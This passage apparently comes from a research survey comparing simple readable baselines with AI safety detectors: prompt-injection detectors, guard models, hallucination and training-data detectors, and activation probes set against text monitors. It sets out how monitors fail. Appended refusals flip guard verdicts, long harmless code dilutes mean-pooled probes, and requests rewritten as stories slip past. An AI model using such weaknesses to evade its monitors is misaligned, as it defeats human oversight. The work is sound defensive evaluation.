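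On 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar topics, the difference almost disappeared. The word-count model wrongly flagged 41% and DeBERTa 38%. DeBERTa wrongly flagged fewer prompts from public datasets (31% against 46%), while the word-count model wrongly flagged fewer of the prompts that the researchers wrote themselves (33% against 48%). Shire and Kim also tried every threshold, but neither model could keep F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest rates while meeting that F1 requirement were 24% for the word-count model and 23% for DeBERTa.

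A fixed list of keywords and patterns, the most readable detector in the study, did far worse. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts. Almost any neural network would look impressive if a company compared it only with this baseline.

Readable baselines can also fail on recordings of agents' actions. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a neural network that looks for injections in the whole sequence of an agent's actions. The paper compares it with a logistic regression retrained on six features, including the number of steps and matches with 26 suspicious keywords. The regression had an F1 of 0.678 on tasks absent from training, while the network reached 0.991 on validation data. The regression is a weak baseline because its six counts ignore the order of the actions, but both models were at least trained on the same recordings.

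### Shortcuts in black-box detectors

A ready-made detector can have the same problem as a classifier trained on a random split. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen such detectors at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a dataset of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for agents. PIGuard's published training data contain 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These don't include the attacks Liu used for testing, but they have the same format as the test inputs and come from the same generator.

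At its normal threshold, PIGuard also flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. One of these, a banking tool's confirmation that the user's password had been updated, received the highest possible score.

Horizon-Labs, the best-performing detector on AgentDojo, caught 82.2% of the injections, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the test. The detector had trained on similar inputs, namely documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Black-box detectors can therefore work on unseen datasets, at least when they have trained on similar kinds of input. Liu didn't include a word-frequency classifier trained on the same data, so the results don't show how much of this success requires a neural network.

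Guard models that judge a chatbot's answers can also learn a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training dataset. It contains 10,651 answers in which a chatbot refuses a harmful request, all labelled "harmless". A model trained on these examples can learn to treat refusal phrases as proof that an answer is safe, even if harmful content follows.

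To test this, Feng and colleagues added short refusals to otherwise unchanged harmful answers and ran nine guard models from six families on them. Depending on the model, at least one of the refusals changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for 5% to 38% of the harmful answers. The most vulnerable model, which had trained on WildGuardMix, missed more than half of the harmful answers it had originally caught. Adding unrelated sentences changed its verdict in under 1% of cases, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. Two models whose training data included a wider variety of safe answers were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to unrelated sentences.

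Feng and colleagues partly corrected the shortcut by switching off a small share of each network's components. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts in seven models from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

Counting labels reveals the imbalance in WildGuardMix, without access to a guard model. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same answers would probably give refusal phrases large weights toward "harmless". A developer who read those weights could add harmful answers that contain refusals before training the guard model.

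## Hallucination and training-data detectors matched by surface cues

A shortcut can undermine a series of papers as well as a single detector. The length of a language model's answer predicts false statements almost as well as some methods built to detect them. Similarly, when researchers tried to determine whether a model had trained on a particular text, counting the words in the text worked better than examining the model. Answer length is a real signal, since longer answers tend to contain more errors, but word counts worked because of how researchers had collected the texts.

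### Semantic entropy and answer length

A language model hallucinates when it presents false or unsupported information as fact. Semantic entropy is a well-known way of detecting this in short answers. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and group the answers that have the same meaning. In its simplest form, the score is

semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × ln p)

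where p is the share of the answers in a group. If all ten answers name Paris, the entropy is 0. If five name Paris and five name Lyon, it is 0.69, and if they name ten different cities, it is 2.30. A high score suggests that the model is guessing.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared semantic entropy and other detectors with answer length. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered 11,602 questions from three question sets ten times each, with five examples of short answers in the prompt. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether the answers were right. The AUROCs below are averages over the three sets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it, and EigenScore measures how much the model's internal states vary across the ten answers.

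| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Spread of the ten answers' lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Mean length of the ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

The best length measure came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy for both models, but it was a different measure for each. The spread of lengths did well for Llama but was the worst detector in the table for Mistral. Someone who had to choose a measure before seeing the results might have picked mean length, which was 0.05 behind semantic entropy for Llama. Mean length and spread also require ten answers per question, so they save only the step of comparing meanings. The length of a single answer requires no extra answers, and it trailed semantic entropy by 0.10 for Llama and 0.04 for Mistral.

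When the models saw no example answers, semantic entropy's lead over the best length measure grew to 0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, while EigenScore's lead was only about 0.01. The comparison with length is therefore much more of a problem for EigenScore than for semantic entropy.

The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, though few people would call them that. Length can help to pick out refusals, because "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". A short list of phrases could find most of them too. With the example answers, Llama declined 692 questions in one set and 924 in another, more than a quarter of the answers counted as wrong in each. Refusals can't explain much of the result for Mistral, however, which declined only 358 of the 11,602 questions.

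### Labels that penalized long answers

Some detectors had looked much better in earlier tests, partly because of how researchers decided which answers were wrong. Many used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and a reference answer, then computes an F1 score from the share of each answer's words that the series covers. Researchers typically labeled an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score was below 0.3.

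Suppose the reference answer is a single word and a model gives that word in a correct answer of n words. Precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

A correct answer of five words scores 0.33 and passes, while one of six words scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer was "1813", and the model's full sentence of 12 words, which named Jane Austen and the year, scores only 0.15. But if a model says a television season had "23 episodes" when it had 24, half of the words match and the wrong answer passes with 0.5.

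On one question set, the overlap labels marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct, while GPT-4o mini accepted 39.0%. So the labels rejected at least four out of five answers that GPT-4o mini accepted. A detector that flagged long answers would agree with these labels very often, even if it could not recognize a false statement.

On these answers, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with the overlap labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o mini's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Because guessing gets 0.5, a more informative measure is perplexity's advantage over guessing, which fell by about three quarters.

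Used as a detector, the length of a single answer scored 0.934 with the overlap labels but 0.634 when the same answers were labeled differently. With the overlap labels, it was the best of the nine methods compared, ahead of every detector that examined the model's probabilities or internal states. Including length as a baseline would have given researchers a good reason to check their labels.

GPT-4o mini makes mistakes too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and their agreement was 0.72 with GPT-4o mini but only 0.14 with the overlap labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 200 were answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures probably exaggerate how much worse the overlap labels are in general. The choice of labels also mattered much less for Llama, where the average AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.751 with one kind of label and 0.760 with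 the other.

### Why longer answers contain more errors

Length still predicts errors when the labels are good. One reason is that most datasets count an answer as a hallucination if it contains at least one unsupported statement. If each statement has a probability q of being wrong, independently of the others, then an answer with n statements has this probability of containing an error:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

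With q = 5%, an answer with two statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 64% chance, even though the individual statements are equally reliable.

Real answers show a similar pattern. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported passages in models' summaries and answers. Llama-2-13B's answers contained an unsupported passage in 27% of cases among the shortest fifth and 85% among the longest fifth. The number of tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the best of the study's 46 detectors.

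The pattern also occurs in medicine. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six AI models on 856 chest X-rays, with three kinds of question for each image. Depending on the model, between 62% and 82% of outputs contained a hallucination, counting both invented and missed findings. Outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without.

A readable baseline, a logistic regression on length alone, had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the kind of question and the number of findings in the image raised it only to 0.858. Wang and Li also report an AUROC of 0.782 for length over all the outputs. A logistic regression on a single feature ranks outputs in the same order as the feature itself, so the 0.843 presumably comes from a different selection of outputs.

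Length partly stands for the kind of question here. When the five models that write free text had to suggest possible diagnoses, they wrote long answers, and more than 96% of these contained a hallucination. Their answers to yes-or-no questions were short, and the rate varied from 21% to 65%. Anyone who knew only the question could therefore have made a good guess. Within each kind of question, length had these AUROCs:

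| Question | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| Suggest possible diagnoses | 0.789 |
| Describe all findings | 0.645 |
| Is a certain finding present? | 0.449 |

Length is still useful for open questions, but it is slightly worse than guessing for yes-or-no questions, so a hospital that used one length limit for all questions would be misled about how well the limit worked. Wang and Li's best limit, 745 characters, flagged 68.7% of the outputs with hallucinations and 10.7% of the others, but many of those flags must have depended on what the user asked.

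### Comparing answers of similar length

A detector's scores can correlate with answer length even if the detector isn't measuring length. Wrong answers tend to be longer, and models tend to be less confident in them, so confidence and length will be correlated even if neither affects the other. *The First Token Knows* (2026) checks for this in a detector based on a model's confidence in the first token of its answer. It measures the correlation between confidence and length after removing the effect of correctness from both. For a Llama model, the correlation shrank from −0.16 to −0.02 on one question set but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on another, so some dependence on length remained there.

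EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Their shared connection with correctness doesn't explain correlations this high, because neither EigenScore nor length predicts correctness very well, so that connection could produce only a weak correlation between them. Semantic entropy had lower correlations with length, 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

Comparing answers of similar length tests a detector more directly. Agnimo and colleagues divided the RAGTruth answers into fifths by length. Within a fifth, the AUROC of length was only 0.54 to 0.57 for Llama-2-13B. That fall is largely automatic, because lengths vary little within a fifth. The other detectors' performance within each fifth is more informative.

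One of them uses the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer. This probability shrinks with every added token, so the detector's score depends partly on length. Even so, it and a related method kept AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 in all five groups for a Mistral model. For the two Llama-2 models, they were close to chance or worse. Whether these detectors detect anything beyond length seems to depend on the model.

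A detector from August 2026 did far better in this kind of test. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) studied AI agents that invent details when they use a tool. For example, a user asks for a flight to Sydney, and the agent books one for a date the user never mentioned. The detector is a small trained addition to the agent's language model. It processes the model's internal states while the model writes the tool call (the instruction to the tool), then identifies the invented detail. The paper compared it with a separate language model that was fine-tuned on the same 16,000 examples but receives only the text.

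| Length of the tool call | Share with invented details | AUROC of the detector | AUROC of the text judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 89 characters | 45% | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90 to 127 characters | 61% | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128 to 173 characters | 58% | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174 to 853 characters | 70% | 0.955 | 0.903 |

The detector led in every band, and length can hardly explain AUROCs above 0.95 among tool calls of similar length. It also led among the longest tenth, but with only 31 calls the difference there could easily be due to chance.

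This shows that a hallucination detector can be much better than a length baseline, but not that the older methods are. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.639 on this task, because the agents confidently invented the same details every time. A readable rule that checks whether a detail occurs word for word in the conversation got 0.670. The rule's weakness is that about half of the invented details also occurred in the conversation, but it needs neither the model's internal states nor repeated answers.

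The detector's lead over the text judge also depended on the agent. When the agent used a different language model and unfamiliar tools, the detector scored 0.649 and the judge 0.630.

### Finding training data without looking at the model

A membership-inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. An author might want to know whether a company used her book, or a researcher whether the training data included the answers to a test. Most attacks use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the text, because these tend to be higher for text from the training data.

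To test an attack, researchers need texts that the model trained on (members) and similar texts that it didn't (non-members). The cleanest method is to set aside a random part of the data before training. But most companies don't publish such a split, and few researchers can afford to train a large model themselves, so many assemble their test sets afterwards. WikiMIA, a popular dataset, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events since the start of 2023 as non-members.

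*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tried to classify the texts without using the model. Its simplest rule extracts every date in a text and predicts that the text is a member if the latest date is before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, this rule detected 52.3% of the members in WikiMIA and a word-count classifier detected 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

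In total, baselines without access to the model scored higher than the best published attacks on eight datasets. On three of these, the margin was less than one percentage point, so those results are better described as ties. Even a tie is a problem, because a baseline that never uses the model should do no better than guessing in a sound test.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Members detected by best published attack | Members detected without the model |
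|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

### How dates and formats gave the answer away

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*. Their classifier combines 500 small decision trees that use only word counts. It had AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.994 on two versions of WikiMIA, and its most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". Pages about events usually mention the year, so the classifier could separate old events from new ones.

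Removing the years isn't enough, because a text's date also affects its topics, spelling and format. Papers posted on arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. GPT-4 came out that March, and the conference's deadline was that month too.

The Project Gutenberg dataset shows how hard it is to remove such differences. Its creators matched the books by original year of publication, between 1850 and 1910. But the members were added to the Gutenberg website before February 2019 and the non-members later, after the site had changed the ending of some links from ".htm" to ".html". A classifier could use the links on the information page at the front of each book to tell members from non-members. When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, they still detected 16.6%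 of members at a 1% false positive rate.

Members and non-members also differed in ways unrelated to dates. For the image captions, a program had translated the non-members into English from other languages. It couldn't produce certain special characters, such as the non-breaking space, so a caption that contained one was almost certainly a member.

The weights of these baselines were at least as useful as their scores. An AUROC of 0.99 suggests that something is wrong with WikiMIA, and the years at the top of the list of weights show what it is. A more complex classifier might have scored the same without helping anyone find the cause.

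### Do the attacks work on matched data?

A baseline can beat an attack even if the attack didn't learn the same cue. The attack might have detected real traces of training that the test couldn't separate from the dates. Researchers need to test the attack on data without the cue to find out.

The Pile, a public collection of texts for training language models, has a random test split. On seven parts of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55, about as good as guessing. They also ran published attacks on a model trained on the Pile, using a version of the data from which other researchers had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. None of the attacks did significantly better than guessing either. So most of the success that earlier papers reported seems to have come from the datasets.

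Some members and non-members in the Pile are near copies of each other, which makes them harder for any attack to tell apart. But removing the copies can create a new cue. In the Pile's GitHub code, moderate removal raised the word-count AUROC from 0.507 to 0.679, and strict removal raised it to 0.860. Because so much of the code has near copies, the non-members left after removal are mostly unusual files, which a classifier can recognize.

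*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026), a replication, reports similar results. Its word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA and 0.646 on MIMIR, the better-matched version of the Pile with moderate removal. A date rule got only 0.556 on MIMIR. Maricato describes the members and non-members in MIMIR as identically distributed, but a text-only score of 0.646 suggests that some difference remains. The GitHub files are a likely cause, given what Meeus and colleagues found.

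Maricato also measured how much an attack adds to the word counts, which is more informative than comparing their scores. The attack gives the model the beginning of a text and compares the model's continuation with the real one. Adding the attack to the word counts raised the AUROC by 0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.024). *CheckMIABench* (2026) likewise found no attack that was significantly better than guessing on another cleaned version of the Pile, for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), most methods are close to guessing when members and non-members come from the same distribution.

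Language models can leak their training data. Maricato took 500 documents from the Pile, each containing a real email address or telephone number, and gave a model the text just before it. The model produced the exact address or number for 83 of the documents, but not when given unrelated text instead. A word-count classifier can't reproduce such details. Most documents aren't affected, so comparing AUROCs, which average over all documents, would miss the harm that matters most to the people whose details leak.

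### Cues that exist outside the test

Length and dates both gave simple baselines high scores, but they should be handled differently. Long answers from a deployed model do contain more errors, so a hospital could use length to decide which AI-written reports a radiologist should check first. A new detector would have to show that it adds information beyond length.

The date cue has no such use. In a dispute about a novel from 2015, everyone already knows that the book is older than the model, and the date rule would classify every novel from that year as training data, whether or not the company had used it. If an attack loses to this rule on WikiMIA, researchers need a better dataset, because they can't use WikiMIA to find out which attack works best. The cue exists only because of where the two groups of texts came from, much like the system message that identified one of Fomin's prompt-injection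 datasets.

The overlap labels caused a different problem by exaggerating a real cue. Only the results with better labels are much evidence of how well length would work in practice. Even a real cue can disappear when conditions change, as happened with yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Length may also be a poor thing to optimize. Training a model to avoid a length-based detector might shorten its answers without reducing the errors per statement, and reward models have their own problem with length.

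Sometimes you can't tell from the score alone which kind of cue a baseline has found. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about companies' financial filings. The hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. Both answers in a pair respond to the same question about the same document, so the kind of question can't explain the difference, though it partly did for the X-rays.

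But a dataset like this needs a wrong answer for every right one, and how its creators obtained the wrong answers could affect their length. If they asked a language model to write plausible false answers, for example, the model might have added details to make them convincing. A length rule would then do well on the dataset but fail on ordinary mistakes. A company could check this by letting its own model answer a sample of such questions, having people mark the errors, and comparing the lengths of the right and wrong answers.

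## Linear probes against language-model monitors

A linear probe takes a model's activations as input, so it requires access to the model, unlike counting the words in an answer or measuring its length. The main alternative to a probe is a text monitor, which needs only the text of the conversation. Since 2025, researchers at Google, Anthropic and elsewhere have compared the two, mostly to find out how much computation a probe can save.

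### How a probe turns activations into a score

The simplest probe is mean-pooled, which means that it averages over all the tokens of a text:

score = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens, xⱼ lists the activations for token j at one layer, and w lists one learned weight per activation. The product w·xⱼ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a fixed starting value. Logistic regression then converts the score into a probability, as it does for word counts. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained a probe like this on Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has 5,376 activations per token at each layer. The probe therefore had only 5,377 numbers to learn, the weights and b.

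Because the score is a sum, anyone can split it exactly into parts, for example by activation. Oldfield and colleagues similarly split the score of an extended probe that also multiplies pairs of activations. A request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb scored 18.11, and two of the pairs that raised the score most added 0.005 each. Those figures are exact, but nobody knows what the activations involved, such as 4830 and 2483, stand for. The researchers concede that people can't easily interpret such combinations.

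Splitting the score by token is more useful because it shows which words raised the score. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) plots token scores for a similar probe. In a prompt about money laundering, the highest scores were at "money" and "launder". A moderator could check those words in seconds. However, a token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so a high score at "launder" may come from the word itself or from the whole sentence up to that point. In a word-frequency classifier, the weight for "launder" applies only to that word.

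### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a chatbot's answer, such as medical advice to a patient, could have serious consequences. They used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 training texts and tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical reports and social-media posts about mental health. They compared the probes with text monitors, which were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave some of these monitors only instructions and fine-tuned others on the same training texts.

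The best probes had an average AUROC of about 0.92, roughly level with text monitors of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B did better when it read the conversations itself (0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another). The difference was clearer at a 1% false positive rate, where the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor detected 55%. The best probe gave some tokens more weight than others, although a mean-pooled probe had only a slightly lower AUROC.

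The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a text monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the company already runs Llama-3.3-70B to answer its users. A company that rents a model without access to its activations can't use a probe.

Both kinds of monitor would probably do worse on real traffic, because the researchers discarded test conversations that GPT-4o labeled ambiguous, which made the remaining ones easier to classify. GPT-4o also provided the labels for the test data. When the researchers labeled a sample themselves, their labels matched GPT-4o's on 87% of it and each other's on 78%.

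### Removing words that gave the answer away

The first training texts that GPT-4o wrote relied too much on a few words to convey whether the stakes were high. McKenzie and colleagues therefore trained a word-count classifier and looked at its most important words. "Crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" pointed to low stakes. The team removed the texts that contained the most misleading words before training the probes. Few studies use a readable model to fix a black box's training data, though doing so takes very little effort.

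The repair was incomplete. The finished probe rated a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score even when the situation was serious.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a word-frequency classifier, which did far worse than the probe on the test datasets. This is good evidence that the probe had learned more than a list of words. But all the test data came from unfamiliar sources, which put the word-frequency classifier at a disadvantage. Such classifiers also failed to detect jailbreaks when the sources were unfamiliar. The probe improved considerably after training on only 32 examples from the new sources, and with more examples it overtook the instructed Llama-3.3-70B. The word-frequency classifier and the fine-tuned text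 monitors didn't get this extra training, so the study doesn't show how they would compare with the probe at a company that labels some of its own traffic.

### Google's test on cyberattacks

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the competing text monitors were three Gemini models with written instructions. The test consisted of nine datasets:

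- Five contained attacks. These were short requests, requests hidden in a huge amount of computer code, conversations that slowly turned malicious, short requests with known jailbreaks applied, and requests that Gemini had rewritten as stories.
- Two contained hard harmless prompts, such as questions about how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.
- Two contained ordinary harmless prompts, one short and one long. The long ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

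To compare the classifiers on a single number, the researchers used a weighted error. Their published results fit this formula:

weighted error = (5 × average miss rate + 2 × average false positive rate on hard prompts + 50 × average false positive rate on ordinary prompts) / 57

False alarms on ordinary prompts get the largest weight because almost all traffic is harmless. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 58.8% of attacks on average, and flagged 9.8% of the hard prompts and 0.78% of the ordinary ones. Its weighted average error is (5 × 58.8 + 2 × 9.8 + 50 × 0.78) / 57, or about 6.2%.

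| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 2.21% |
| Selected attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
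| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 8.63% |
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8.77% |

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their attention probes outperforms all the language models, but in their main table Flash and Pro have lower errors than every probe. The differences between the best performers are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

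Flagging nothing gives an error of 8.77%, so an error of 6.18% is less impressive than it sounds. The last row, calculated from the formula for baseline strength, shows that the mean-pooled linear probe achieves only 38% of Flash's improvement over flagging nothing, while the selected attention probe achieves 91%.

The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The researchers first set this weight to 1, then raised it to 5 because the original thresholds let too many attacks through. With the original weights, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, slightly lower than Pro's (0.94%) and well below Flash's (1.32%). A company that cares mostly about false alarms might therefore prefer the probe.

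### Why averaging hides a short attack

The mean-pooled probe missed almost every attack in the long prompts because the harmless code outweighed the harmful request. Suppose a probe flags any text with a score above 0. A harmful request has 50 tokens that score +4 each, and every other token scores −1. If the whole prompt has 100 tokens, the average is

(50 × 4 − 50 × 1) / 100 = +1.5

and the probe flags it. If the same request is in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the attack looks like ordinary code.

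The obvious remedy is to use the highest score anywhere in the text, since no amount of harmless code can lower a maximum. But a longer text offers more opportunities for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless text independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that at least one token does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

Suppose a probe flags a text when any token scores above a threshold, and each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The false positive rate is then 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but the false positive rate still rises with length unless the threshold does too.

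The linear probe with the moving average shows both effects. It has the same kind of weights as the mean-pooled probe, but it uses the highest value of a running average that favors the most recent tokens. It missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of the ordinary long prompts and 75% of the harmless conversations about security, compared with 0.5% and 8% for the mean-pooled probe. Its weighted error was hardly lower than that of flagging nothing.

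The selected attention probe transforms each token's activations with a small neural network, then calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. Averaging makes a single odd token less likely to trigger the probe, and using the highest average prevents text outside that window from diluting an attack. An ordinary attention probe, which computes its weighted averages over the whole text, missed 88% of the long attacks. Training on long prompts reduced that to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

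Flash remained better on the attacks that required following a conversation or a story. It missed 14% of the conversations that turned malicious, compared with 26% for the selected probe, and 21% of the requests rewritten as stories, compared with 42%. The probes' training data included only 41 malicious conversations, which may explain part of the gap on conversations.

### Do probes need to be nonlinear?

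In Google's table, the linear probe with the moving average missed 3% of the known jailbreaks, while the mean-pooled linear probe missed 70%. Both flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. The second probe's failure on jailbreaks therefore seems to come more from mean pooling than from linearity.

Google's linear probes may also have been badly tuned. On a set of ordinary classification tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression from an earlier study reached 0.944. They explain that they chose their training settings for much larger probes. Developers can evidently neglect a simple baseline as easily as an interpretable one. Better tuning might have reduced the linear probe's misses on short attacks, but it couldn't have prevented dilution in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

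Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic got much better results from a linear probe by changing how they trained it. Their probe scores a conversation while the model is still writing, so it can't wait for an average over the whole text. They made three main changes:

1. The probe uses the activations of every layer of the model (Claude Sonnet 4) instead of one layer.
2. During training, it averages its scores over 16 neighboring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag.
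3. Training gives more weight to the parts of a conversation that the probe finds most suspicious.

The third change addresses a problem with the labels. A conversation labeled "harmful" often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that beginning too. The researchers weight each position in proportion to e raised to the power of its score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 55 times (e⁴) as much as one with a score of −1. Training then barely penalizes the probe for rating the beginning as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

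The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded against the probe. It performed almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a classifier about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which ordinary conversations rarely contain. The researchers cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't show whether the probe would detect an attack in one of Google's long prompts.

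Oldfield and colleagues compared linear and nonlinear probes more directly, since all their probes used the same averaged activations. They trained the probes on WildGuardMix, the dataset whose refusals misled guard models, but the probes classified prompts instead of answers. The F1 scores are percentages.

| Classifier | Learned parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial probe | 1,381,889 | 88.50 |
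| Neural-network probe | 1,382,147 | 88.20 |
| Linear probe | 5,377 | 86.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | unknown | 86.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | unknown | 83.24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | about 8 billion | 76.85 |

At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the neural-network probe scored only 1.34 points higher than the linear probe, despite having 257 times as many parameters. At layer 32, which did better on validation data, the gap was 0.46 points (88.49 for the neural network and 88.03 for the linear probe). On a Qwen model, the two probes were practically tied. The choice of layer therefore mattered about as much as whether the probe was linear.

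The probes' lead over the language models is less impressive than it looks. The probes had trained on tens of thousands of prompts from WildGuardMix, while the language models had only a short, largely unoptimized instruction. On prompts held out from the training set, every probe in the layer-32 comparison scored about 98, ten points higher than on the official test set. On ToxicChat, which uses a different standard of harm, the linear probe's F1 fell to 46.27 and the polynomial probe's to 57.66. The polynomial probe's advantage over the linear probe was larger there than on WildGuardMix.

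### Probes in front of language models

A company can also use both in a cascade, with the probe as the first stage. The probe then needs a high detection rate, but it can have a higher false positive rate than would be acceptable if every flag led to a refusal. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a false positive rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable for a first stage.

Kramár and colleagues' cascade accepts prompts with a probe score below one threshold, flags those above a higher one and sends the rest to a Gemini model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. It could also have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade matches Flash at a much lower cost.

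The mean-pooled probe would make a poor first stage for long prompts. A diluted attack gets about the same score as harmless code, so no reasonable threshold would send diluted attacks to Flash without also sending most of the harmless code. The cascade of a keyword filter, LightGBM and Mamba failed in a related way, letting attacks through when LightGBM classified them as harmless with high confidence.

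Choosing which cases the probe should pass to the monitor is harder in practice than in a balanced test. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the conversations with probe scores closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and monitor's scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor, passing on 40% of conversations worked as well as running the monitor on all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the two groups. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the median score belongs to an ordinary conversation, and this method would send the monitor mostly harmless text. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend their setup for real deployments.

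Anthropic's system uses a single threshold. The probe scores every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) then determines the outcome. The probe can't block anything alone, so most of its false alarms only add some computation.

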